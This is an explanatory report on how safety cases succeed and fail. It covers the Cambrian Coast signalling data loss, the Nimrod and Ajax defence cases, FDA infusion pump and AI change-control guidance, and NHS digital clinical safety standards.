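For a significant change, the company defines the system, identifies the hazards, and shows that it has controlled each one. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly. A comparison is acceptable only if the other system has proved safe in use, has similar functions, and works in similar conditions. An independent assessor examines the work and writes a report. The company then declares in writing that it has controlled the risks, and must justify any disagreement with the assessor.

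This is much like preparing and reviewing a safety case, although the company proposing the change decides whether it is significant. That gives the company a reason to call the change minor if it wants to avoid paying for an independent assessment. The method came too late for the design of a new signalling system in Wales, where engineers justified one component by comparing it with a French version that was not yet in use.

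### The Cambrian Coast failure

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast. In 2011 they became Britain's test site for the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces signals beside the track with a screen in the driver's cab. The radio block centre, a computer at the control centre in Machynlleth, sends each train permission to proceed and its speed limits. Equipment on the train enforces those limits.

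Signallers enter temporary speed limits at a separate terminal. In October 2017 there were seven, all on the Cambrian Coast line, to protect people at level crossings who could not see far enough along the track. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how all seven disappeared.

Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train requested permission to use a stretch of line that the system had already given to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do when it could not resolve a conflict. This was happening 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits, which were held in volatile memory, and the terminal's server was supposed to send them again.

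This time it did not. As instructed, the signallers compared the limits on their screen with a printed list. All seven were on the screen, with green flags indicating that the radio block centre had them. The button to resume service was also active, so the signallers let the trains run.

Three trains travelled along the coast the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. At that speed a train reaches a crossing in three-eighths of the time it would take at 30 km/h, so someone who had looked, seen nothing and started to cross might not have got clear. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported that the information on his screen was wrong, and a technician found that the speed limits were missing.

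The cause was the Operation thread, a small part of the server's software that passed the speed limits to the radio block centre and processed the reply that showed the signallers which limits were in force. When the thread stopped, the speed limits did not reach the radio block centre, and the terminal received no new information and went on displaying the limits from before the restart. Automatic alarms monitored the data links on either side of the thread, which were still working, but nothing monitored the thread itself.

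RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the thread. It could not confirm this, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the server's logs while trying to get the trains running again. The evidence that the thread stopped is stronger, because the supplier reproduced the same symptoms in a laboratory by stopping it, and further tests found no other failure that matched.

### An independent check that was not independent

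Railway engineers rate safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The European specification required level 4, the highest, for control of train speed. At that level, a dangerous failure should occur no more than about once in a hundred million hours, and the target for this system was stricter. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built the terminal and its server only to level 2, which allows failures roughly a hundred times as often. Its designers relied on the signallers' check to compensate for the lower level.

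The reasoning was plausible. An error would reach the trains only if the server failed to send the limits and the signallers then missed the mistake:

rate of undetected errors = rate of failed uploads × probability that the signallers miss one

If signallers had missed only one failed upload in a hundred, the check would have reduced the risk a hundredfold. But the same thread supplied both the upload and the screen, so the probability that they would miss this failure was 1, and the check did not reduce the risk. The shuttle log had the same flaw, because it opened an entry only when the detector had found a pedestrian.

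The engineers had nearly identified the problem. Their hazard log required the display to always agree with the data from the radio block centre, but the specifications did not require a separate route for that data to the display. Ansaldo engineers in France wrote the software specification, and colleagues in Spain developed the software from it, probably without knowing that the two routes had to be separate. The test meant to check the display did not include this kind of failure, and Ansaldo could not produce any analysis that had considered one.

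Experience in service would have been a poor way to find the fault. The system probably restarted about 70 times between 2011 and the failure. Even if the speed limits had returned correctly every time, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4%, or one failure in 23 restarts.

### How the evidence got through

The European standard for railway signalling describes separate safety cases for a reusable product, a type of application that combines several products, and a particular installation. Nobody wrote a product safety case for the speed-limit terminal. Ansaldo had developed the terminal for a high-speed line in eastern France as well as for Wales, and the French railway company, SNCF, had not asked for one. For the Cambrian lines, Ansaldo instead analysed the differences between the Welsh and French versions.

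Its safety report stated that the French product met its safety requirements, but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French engineers later moved the temporary speed limits into memory that survived a restart. They did this for convenience, because the staff who would have had to check the limits on that line worked in a different place from the signallers, but it also removed the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers were checking their screens.

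The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen a full independent assessment of the correct French version, so it raised an observation in its most serious category and asked for one. Ansaldo sent SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French signalling system. Five of the comments concerned the terminal, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this as evidence that someone had independently assessed the terminal, and closed its observation before the French system had entered service.

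In Assurance 2.0's terms, the assessor found a good defeater but accepted a weak refutation of it. The comments did not show how thoroughly SNCF had examined the terminal, and they could not cover changes it had yet to make. RAIB points out that the assessor could have asked for more evidence or left the observation open. Network Rail's review panel, which decided whether to accept the safety case, would then have seen more clearly that the product safety case was missing, and might have asked for more evidence.

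Network Rail was the client, and the European standards gave it a large part in setting and reviewing the safety requirements. It had little experience of the technology, so it hired contractors who had worked on similar projects and set up expert review groups. But it did not ask the groups or the independent assessor to examine the terminal's specifications critically. A separate body checked the signalling against European technical rules, but those rules did not cover the terminal. As a result, none of the organisations that reviewed the project had the job of finding this fault.

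RAIB concluded that a product safety case, done rigorously, would probably have exposed the weakness in the software. Hitachi STS, which now owns Ansaldo's business, replied that one would have been impossible because the terminal ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB's conclusion depends heavily on the safety case being rigorous, since the engineers who missed the shared thread in their hazard analysis might have missed it again when writing a safety case. But they would at least have had to state the conditions under which the terminal was safe, and an assessor could then have asked whether the signallers' screen was independent.

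The current rule on comparisons would have helped more directly. It would have excluded the French system as the reference, because that system had no record of safe use when Network Rail accepted the Welsh one.

### What changed afterwards

Staff at Machynlleth changed their procedure first. After each restart, they had to enter the speed limits by hand and send out a test train before normal service resumed. They later replaced the test train with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger, which provided the independent view that the terminal had not. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the speed limits.

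The permanent repair took four and a half years. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from ORR to the accident investigators, records that since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart, as the French one does. Network Rail tested the new system and showed that this failure could no longer occur. But the tests were only a small part of the argument for the software, because testing cannot guarantee that software will always work. The main evidence is that Hitachi followed the European standards for developing it. The Network Certification Body, a subsidiary of Network Rail, assessed whether it had, and a Network Rail panel made the final review.

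RAIB had also recommended that Network Rail write a mandatory procedure for its role as a client, including what to do when a supplier reuses a system that someone else has accepted. RSSB responded with a new industry standard on applying the European rules to software. It also published a library of software failures, mostly from other industries, for railway engineers to learn from.

When RAIB published its findings, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, described a wider problem. Companies build digital systems from "black boxes", some bought off the shelf or built for another purpose, and may not fully understand how each box can fail or how it will interact with the others and with the people using it. He wanted digital railways to detect their own failures and report them to signallers, who in this case had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

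## Why did safety cases fail in British defence?

The Ministry of Defence buys its own equipment, operates it and largely decides for itself when it is safe to use. For most of that equipment, no outside body does what HSE did for the railways. A weak safety case can therefore get through if people inside the ministry don't challenge it or don't pass bad news upwards. An official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 examined in detail how this happens. Problems with the Ajax armoured vehicle, which a minister declared ready for operations in November 2025, offer a way to judge what the ministry learned.

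### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled in the air during a routine mission over Helmand in Afghanistan. Fuel leaked onto an exposed pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees and caught fire. The fire was low in the fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

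The danger went back to the original design and to modifications from the 1960s onwards. Crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s but, according to Haddon-Cave, the leaks caused no alarm because people had come to regard them as normal. By the early 2000s the RAF was flying the aircraft harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing their retirement.

The Nimrod safety case should have caught the problem. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, and the work took four years and cost more than £400,000. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser, and the ministry's Nimrod project team accepted the result. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, criticised all three organisations.

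The engineers had listed fuel near the hot air duct as hazard H73. But when BAE Systems handed the safety case over, about 40% of the hazards, including H73, were still open, which means that nobody had finished assessing them or showing that they were under control. The ministry signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation, and the project team later classed H73 as tolerable.

The argument was therefore visibly incomplete. Under Assurance 2.0, which came much later, an unresolved doubt about a fire hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. The Nimrod documents still concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases generally started from that conclusion. The Nimrod fleet's 30 years of flying made it easy to believe, but that record was weak evidence because the aircraft had aged, its use had changed, and the record included the fuel leaks.

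The review of the safety case was a separate failure. Anyone who compared the conclusion with the list of hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished, even without knowing anything about fuel systems. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, the Nimrod's home base, were best able to judge the pipe itself, but none of them helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

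Warnings had also failed to reach senior levels. In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that Nimrod crews were short of people, experience and serviceable aircraft, and that safety could suffer. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus", according to the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* in Haddon-Cave's review (2009). The ministry then abolished the inspectorate, along with full airworthiness audits and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF. It also told the organisation that supported the aircraft to cut its costs by 20% in about five years.

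The Nimrod project team had to deliver those savings while supporting two wars and keeping old aircraft in service. Its leader told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when a senior tier of airworthiness supervision above him disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures over the safety case but did not excuse them. The chapter makes a good case that the cuts weakened supervision. It is harder to know whether a better-supervised team would have found the fire risk, since the ministry had not monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past failures of the hot air ducts.

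### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave concluded that the military had developed a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced documents instead of looking for danger. He listed a dozen shortcomings, several of which resembled Cullen's criticisms of the railways. Many of the others came from how the ministry bought safety cases. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, and long reports helped the consultants justify their fees. The consultants gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, they collected decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as designed, without considering how they had aged. Auditors then checked that everyone had followed the procedure.

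He also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had done much to develop Goal Structuring Notation. Kelly described seven traps. The first was the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers decide that redesign would be too expensive and argue instead that something else makes up for the defect. The designers of the Welsh signalling terminal reasoned similarly when they relied on signallers to compensate for software built to a lower standard.

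Kelly thought the biggest trap was to make a document the aim of the work. A related trap is to smooth over awkward details. For example, engineers may draw a diagram claiming that every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated, and cite a hazard log that shows a less clear-cut picture. The other traps are writing a routine safety case that piles up detail without making an argument, never opening the safety case again, having a team that can build an argument but nobody who can challenge it, and using a colourful diagram that makes weak reasoning look convincing.

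Haddon-Cave worried about the size of the diagrams, some of which were several yards long, and about the claim they started from. If the top claim is that the aircraft is safe, engineers will tend to look for evidence to support it. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid preferred to claim that the risks are controlled and to list where they are not yet controlled well enough. Having 40% of the hazards still open contradicts that claim, but an author who starts from "the aircraft is safe" can treat the same hazards as unfinished administrative work.

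### What Haddon-Cave recommended, and what the ministry did

Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would assume safety from the start. Each type of aircraft or vehicle would have a single short risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed services and their regulator would write it instead of paying industry to do so, and the people who operated and maintained the equipment would play a major part.

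Writing the case in-house would have dealt directly with the absence of the Kinloss crews, but the manufacturer usually knows the design best. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case, which is a harder problem because a regulator is badly placed to reject a case it owns. In the nuclear industry, the operator owns the safety case and the regulator judges it.

The ministry adopted much of the organisational reform. In 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the teams that buy and support aircraft. It also made named commanders duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. It did not adopt the new name and still asks for safety cases in its guidance. It also left manufacturers in the process for armoured vehicles, where the manufacturer of Ajax signed one part of that vehicle's safety case.

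### Ajax and the vibration calculator

Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles that General Dynamics builds in south Wales for the British Army. Under the 2014 contract, production would begin before development trials had finished. The Ministry of Defence expected this to speed up delivery and secured a £125 million discount for committing early. The trials ran late, but production went ahead.

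The *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), by the Ministry of Defence's director of health and safety, explains how the Ajax safety case worked. Part 1 set out the safety requirements. Part 2 stated that the design was safe, and General Dynamics signed it jointly with Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement arm. Trial crews worked under Part 2, with a separate letter of safety advice for each activity. Part 3 stated that the vehicle was safe to operate. DE&S signed it to confirm the design, and the Army signed it to confirm that its soldiers would use the vehicle safely.

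DE&S had known since at least December 2018 that early vehicles vibrated badly. In a safety notice, it asked for a design change in the long term. In the meantime, crews were to use a calculator, supplied by General Dynamics, that gave the longest safe time in the vehicle for a given speed and type of ground. The reviewers found no sign that General Dynamics had fitted any engineering solution while soldiers were exposed to potentially excessive noise and vibration.

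Safety therefore depended on the calculator, and a modest error in it would matter a great deal. British law limits whole-body vibration to an average of 1.15 metres per second squared over an eight-hour day. Because exposure depends on the square of the vibration, the legal time in the vehicle is

hours allowed = 8 × (1.15 / vibration)²

If a calculator gives the vibration as 1.15, a soldier may ride for eight hours. If the true figure is twice that, the limit is two hours, and a soldier who relies on the calculator and rides for the full eight will ride for four times as long as is allowed.

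In January 2020 the ministry's scientists warned DE&S that the calculator might be giving figures that were too low. The following month the Army's trials unit recommended postponing the next trials because nobody had verified the data behind the calculator. The trials began in March anyway, after the unit accepted a compromise that let crews stop if they thought they had symptoms of vibration injury. Relying on symptoms offered little protection against damage that develops before anyone notices it.

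Five soldiers from the trials unit went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms in July, and three with possible hearing loss in August. The Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine was measuring noise and vibration in the vehicles that August because General Dynamics had not installed instruments to do so. DE&S and the Army signed Part 3 of the safety case the same month, and the Household Cavalry began training in September. The institute's early, inconclusive results suggested reducing the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres per hour, but nobody did. DE&S stopped soldiers from using the vehicles on 9 November, after a comparison showed that production models had the noise problem too.

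The argument failed here because it relied on an unverified calculator. Technical review worked better than it had on Nimrod. Government scientists identified the weak point before the trials began and raised it again in September, but their doubts did not stop anyone from signing.

Reporting upwards also failed. The commander of the trials unit had raised the objection in February through the ordinary chain of command, but had not formally sent it through the duty holders, the separate route for reporting risks to life. In May the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety regulator, issued a report, "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", then withdrew it three days later because of doubts about its evidence and a lack of consultation. The reviewers saw no evidence that ministers heard of the problem before 9 November, ten months after the scientists' first warning. DE&S then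 described it to ministers as a late discovery.

A second, fuller inquiry, led by the barrister Clive Sheldon, reported in 2023. It found errors of judgement but no misconduct, and described the ministry's problems as "systemic, cultural and institutional", according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*. People had been reluctant to raise problems, and senior officials had sometimes been reluctant to hear about them. Markson (2023) reported in *'Fractious' relations between defence bodies exacerbated Ajax safety issues, review finds* that Sheldon also blamed optimism among senior officials and poor relations between the ministry's agencies.

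### The declaration of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, declared that the Ajax vehicle had reached initial operating capability, the stage at which the Army may send a squadron of them on operations. He knew the vehicle's history and had first asked senior people for written assurances. Pollard (2025) later told Parliament, in *Ajax Vehicles*, that the head of the Army and the acting head of procurement had both assured him it was safe, and that a note with their letter called it "demonstrably safe to operate".

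Just over a week later, the Army took Ajax on Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. On 22 November, after eight days, it stopped the exercise because soldiers reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that about 30 were affected, and later counts were 33 and 35. None went to hospital. Pollard suspended the use of Ajax in training and, in December, suspended trials too.

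Pollard also ordered a review of the advice he had received, and announced its findings on 22 January 2026. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reported that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" and that briefings to ministers had left out some of the known risks. The programme's senior official lost the post. Markson also reported that Pollard had withdrawn the declaration that had approved Ajax 11 weeks earlier, although the minister told the Commons in February that he had "paused" it until the safety investigations were complete.

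Pollard has publicly quoted the assurances but not the safety case behind them. When an MP asked in March 2026 what investigations were under way into the safety case and the decision to approve the vehicle, Pollard (2026), in *Ajax Vehicles*, replied that investigations were continuing but gave no details of the safety case's argument. His statements therefore don't show whether the safety case itself was wrong in November 2025, or whether it contained warnings that the letters to the minister left out. The January findings suggest that the letters were at least part of the problem, because officials knew of risks that ministers did not.

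The minister's precaution may have been less useful than it looked. He asked whether the vehicle was safe, but "demonstrably safe" is only the top claim of a safety case, without the argument that supports it. Officials would have found it harder to reassure him if he had asked for the most serious unresolved hazards and the names of the people worried about them.

### Was the vehicle unsafe, or the way soldiers used it?

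The Army's safety investigators, who finished their work in April 2026, measured noise and vibration below the legal limits and found no single cause for the soldiers' symptoms. Pollard (2026) listed the likely contributors as wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, uneven training and experience, cold, and poor air quality inside the vehicle. Most of the affected soldiers had only temporary symptoms, and all had returned to normal duties. A panel of 51 specialists from defence, science, medicine and industry then agreed that Ajax was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). The panel also made 41 recommendations, on subjects from maintenance to motion sickness.

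Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of DE&S told the Public Accounts Committee (2026), the MPs who examine government spending, that the vehicle was sound and the Army had used it outside its operating conditions. According to Army Technology, Reilly said crews had not operated or maintained the vehicles to specification, though not out of "wilful ignorance". General Dynamics pointed to more than 42,000 kilometres of trials with instruments fitted.

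The other reading is that Ajax required too much of soldiers. It is a reconnaissance vehicle, and its crews will sometimes be cold, tired and far from a workshop. If it is safe only when they keep the track tension correct and the bolts tight, its safety case needs evidence that ordinary crews can do this in the field. Without that evidence, "correctly maintained" is a condition nobody has to prove, like "daylight only" on the shuttle's diagram.

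The two readings are compatible, because a vehicle can be safe within its limits but unsafe in service if its users cannot stay within them. Approval should depend on safety in service, so a regulator would have to ask what crews must do to operate the vehicle safely. The ministry's planned improvements suggest that crews had to do too much. They include a device that tensions the tracks automatically and changes to make the vehicle easier to maintain, which would be odd priorities if the existing demands on crews were reasonable.

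If measured noise and vibration were below the legal limits and more than 30 soldiers still became ill, meeting those limits was not enough to show that crews would stay well. The law sets separate limits for noise and vibration, but the soldiers experienced both at once, along with cold and bad air. A safety argument that deals with each hazard separately also has to show that the hazards do no more harm together than they do separately.

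### The Simcock review

Pollard had also commissioned an independent review of the events leading up to the declaration from Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority. It appeared on 30 November 2026. Simcock wrote that, with hindsight, the quality of the vehicle in November 2025 was "well short" of what real operations would have required. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, quotes his description of faults in design and manufacture that made the vehicles "unreliable, impractical to train on, hard to operate, and difficult to maintain". These findings make it much harder to blame the crews for failing to maintain the vehicles properly.

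The review also found serious failures in safety, assurance and listening to soldiers. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that the review found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and that it attributed the misleading advice to optimism and poor communication. This is in some ways more worrying than concealment, because the ministry could punish a few dishonest officials, but honest officials who believe their own reassurance will give it again with the same confidence.

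Simcock noted that Sheldon had already described many of the shortcomings in 2023, although the programme's leadership had changed completely since then. He concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic, rather than bad decisions by a few people or weaknesses in particular procedures. That casts doubt on one of the ministry's remedies, replacing the programme's senior official.

Pollard had announced a more promising remedy in April. The Army would make different named people responsible for operating the vehicles and for maintaining them, so that a commander's wish to use a vehicle could not override concerns about its condition. The approach drew on lessons from aviation, he said, though after Nimrod the ministry had good reason to look there much earlier.

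The ministry has accepted Simcock's findings. It will spend another £2.2 billion on Ajax, mostly on long-term support that it had always planned to buy. This takes the programme's cost above £8 billion. Limited training has resumed. General Dynamics now reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality, which gives the minister a source of information outside his own department, though that source is the manufacturer rather than the soldiers.

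## How do medical regulators use safety cases and approve changing software?

Medical regulators have relied on safety cases less than Britain's railways and armed forces have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for them mainly from makers of infusion pumps, a troublesome device. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires them for health software but seldom checks that they exist. Medical regulation is a more useful example of how to handle software that changes after approval, because FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future versions along with the device.

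### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs, fluids or food into a patient at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, but FDA traced many problems to poor design and engineering. In one fault, the software registered a single key press twice, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could start an infusion of 100.

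In April 2010 FDA published draft guidance asking infusion pump manufacturers for a "safety assurance case", its name for a safety case. FDA described this in the Federal Register as one way to make pumps safer, alongside surveillance of pumps already in use. It ran a trial of the idea before issuing the final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014).

In *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, a talk from FDA's device centre, Chapman (2015) quotes a definition of a safety case that is close to the British one but specifies "valid scientific evidence". A complex pump with unfamiliar risks needs a fuller argument than a simple one. According to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement supporting the new paperwork, the argument should cover hazards from sources including software, hardware, electricity, chemicals, the pump's surroundings and how people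 use it.

For the double key press, a manufacturer might claim that the pump always delivers the rate the nurse intended. It could argue that the keypad ignores a second signal within a few thousandths of a second of the first, and that the pump asks for confirmation of any unusually high rate. The evidence would be keypad tests and trials with nurses. A reviewer could ask whether the manufacturer had tested worn keypads as well as new ones, and whether busy nurses read the confirmation message before accepting it.

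*Tired of Problems With Infusion Pumps*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that every newly developed infusion pump should have its own safety case. A manufacturer that modifies an older pump with no safety case has to write one. FDA guidance is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it must satisfy the agency's reviewers in some other way.

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market without a safety case. Many low-risk devices need no review, and most of the others go through a process called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different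 questions of safety.

A comparison takes less work than a full argument, and it is reasonable when the predicate has a good record and the differences are small. But it doesn't catch faults that the two devices share. If the older pump registers key presses twice, a new pump with the same keypad may be equivalent to it and equally dangerous. The Cambrian railway's engineers also relied on a comparison, with a French system that was not yet in use. Pump makers still compare their device with a predicate under 510(k), but they must also explain in a safety case why the design is safe.

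### England's standards for health software

England requires safety cases for a much wider range of products, from electronic patient records to software that prioritises emergency calls. The Data Coordination Board (DCB) standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Compliance is legally required under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 (NHS England, *Review of digital clinical safety standards*).

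Each standard requires the organisation to keep a log of hazards, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The maker's safety case and the hospital's cover different parts of the same risk. For example, the maker of a prescribing system can show that the software warns a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. Only the hospital can show that staff transferred the allergies correctly from its old records, and that doctors on a busy ward don't dismiss every warning without reading it.

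An NHS organisation must not buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case or put it into use without a safety case of its own. The manufacturer and the organisation each approve their own safety case. This differs from licensing because neither standard requires an outside regulator to accept either one.

Until recently nobody had published figures on how many products complied. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking what digital technologies they used and which had safety assurance. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 204 replied and 178 gave full or partial data, covering 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these, or 70%, had no documented assurance under either standard. In the median organisation, 25.6% of deployments were fully assured.

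BMJ Group gave a lower figure for full assurance, 17%, when it announced a follow-up study in August 2026. The two figures are compatible because the 17% is a share of all the technologies counted together, while the median treats a trust with 20 products the same as one with 500. The pooled figure would be lower if organisations with more software were worse at documenting it.

These results show missing paperwork and don't measure how many of the products are dangerous. Some hospitals may have assessed a product and lost the file. The results also count deployments, so one widely used product without a safety case could add dozens to the total. The real position could be worse, since organisations with poor records may have been less likely to answer the survey. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes that the survey did not cover general practice or adult social care.

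The researchers noted that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, which is probably a large part of the explanation. Unlike an offshore operator, a hospital that installs software without a safety case can usually carry on as before. The follow-up study also discussed assessing products centrally, which could spare each hospital repeating the same work. Each hospital would still have to examine its own wards and records, because some risks depend on how it uses the product.

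NHS England has started a review of both standards to make them more practical and update them for newer technology. Shorter requirements might help organisations that want to comply but lack the staff, though they would do little to change a hospital that has no reason to expect anyone to ask for the document.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA ordinarily requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works well for a pump whose design changes every few years but poorly for machine-learning software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year as it collects more data. If every version needs a new application, the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the delay.

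Congress gave FDA a way round this in December 2022, when it wrote the predetermined change control plan into law. The plan, approved in advance, sets out which later changes a manufacturer may make without a new application and how it must test them. FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance applies to 510(k) and to FDA's two other main routes to market, one for the highest-risk devices and one for new kinds of device with no predicate (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

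The plan has three parts. The first must describe the changes specifically. The manufacturer has to say what it will modify, how it expects performance to change, and whether every hospital will get the same version or each will get one adapted to its own patients.

The second part, the test protocol, describes where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the software, what tests each version must pass, and how users will learn about the update. The manufacturer has to set the pass marks before it sees the results.

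In the impact assessment, the last part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes might interact, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. After approval, the manufacturer can release any version that fits the description and passes the tests, and keeps the records in case FDA inspects them.

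So FDA approves the argument that any version passing these tests will be acceptably safe. Most of the evidence doesn't exist at that point, because the manufacturer supplies the test results later, one version at a time.

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA has cleared it for images from two makes of scanner. It detects 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of X-rays without one. The company wants to retrain it every six months and extend it to a third make of scanner.

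| Change | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| Retrain on new X-rays from the two original scanners | Follow the plan and pass its tests |
| Accept X-rays from the third scanner | Follow the plan, if the plan names this change and sets a test for it |
| Flag more X-rays, to miss fewer cases | Follow the plan, if the result stays within the range it allows |
| Look for broken ribs as well | Apply again, because the intended use is different |
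| Report a result with no radiologist involved | Apply again, for the same reason |

The company sets aside 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that its engineers never use for training. The retrained version finds 370 of them, or 92.5%. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.925 ± 1.96 × √(0.925 × 0.075 / 400) = 0.925 ± 0.026

The lower end is about 90%. If the plan requires at least 88%, the new version passes.

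But only 40 of the 400 X-rays came from the third scanner, and the software found 33 of those, or 82.5%. The same formula gives a lower end of about 71%. A plan with one overall pass mark would let the company release this version to hospitals that use only the third scanner. A better plan sets a separate pass mark for each scanner and requires far more than 40 images from each. Graydon and Holloway found the same weakness in confidence scores, where a good average hid one bad component.

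The impact assessment should also consider false alarms. Suppose the new version correctly passes 87% of healthy X-rays instead of 90%. In a hospital where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, 2,000 X-rays would include 40 cases. The retrained software would find one more case than before and wrongly flag about 59 more healthy patients. That could be a good trade if a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but a bad one if the extra flags push a real emergency down the list.

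Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the company tries 20, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent chances. Engineers who see the scores will also tend to adjust the software to suit those 400 X-rays. The company therefore has to limit how often it uses the test set, or keep replacing it with fresh images.

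US law guards against a long series of small, unreviewed changes becoming the standard for new products. Another manufacturer that wants to use the X-ray software as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA originally cleared, not one the original manufacturer later changed under its plan.

The main limit of these plans is that the manufacturer has to foresee the change and know how to test it. That is feasible for software with one task and a measurable right answer, but much harder for an AI agent whose users keep finding new tasks for it.

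### Diagnosis without a doctor

In both of these examples a clinician makes the final decision. The FDA first authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own in April 2018. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs and, without a specialist needing to look at them, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

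The FDA authorised IDx-DR under narrow operating conditions, for use with one camera model and only in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where the software would be used. It correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

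It therefore missed roughly one patient in eight who needed a referral. That may still be an improvement for people who would otherwise have had no eye exam, and a patient the software misses should have another test a year later. The company, then called IDx, accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. This was sensible because the family doctor who buys the system usually lacks the training to check its answer.

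### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Utah allowed an AI system to do more, based on less evidence. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use its medical chatbot to renew prescriptions. State law normally reserves that task for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test new products.

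The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), expressly does not endorse or approve the technology. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it as a promise by the state not to enforce its professional conduct rules while the company keeps to the contract. The contract works much like a licence because it includes operating conditions, monthly reports and a power to cancel at any time.

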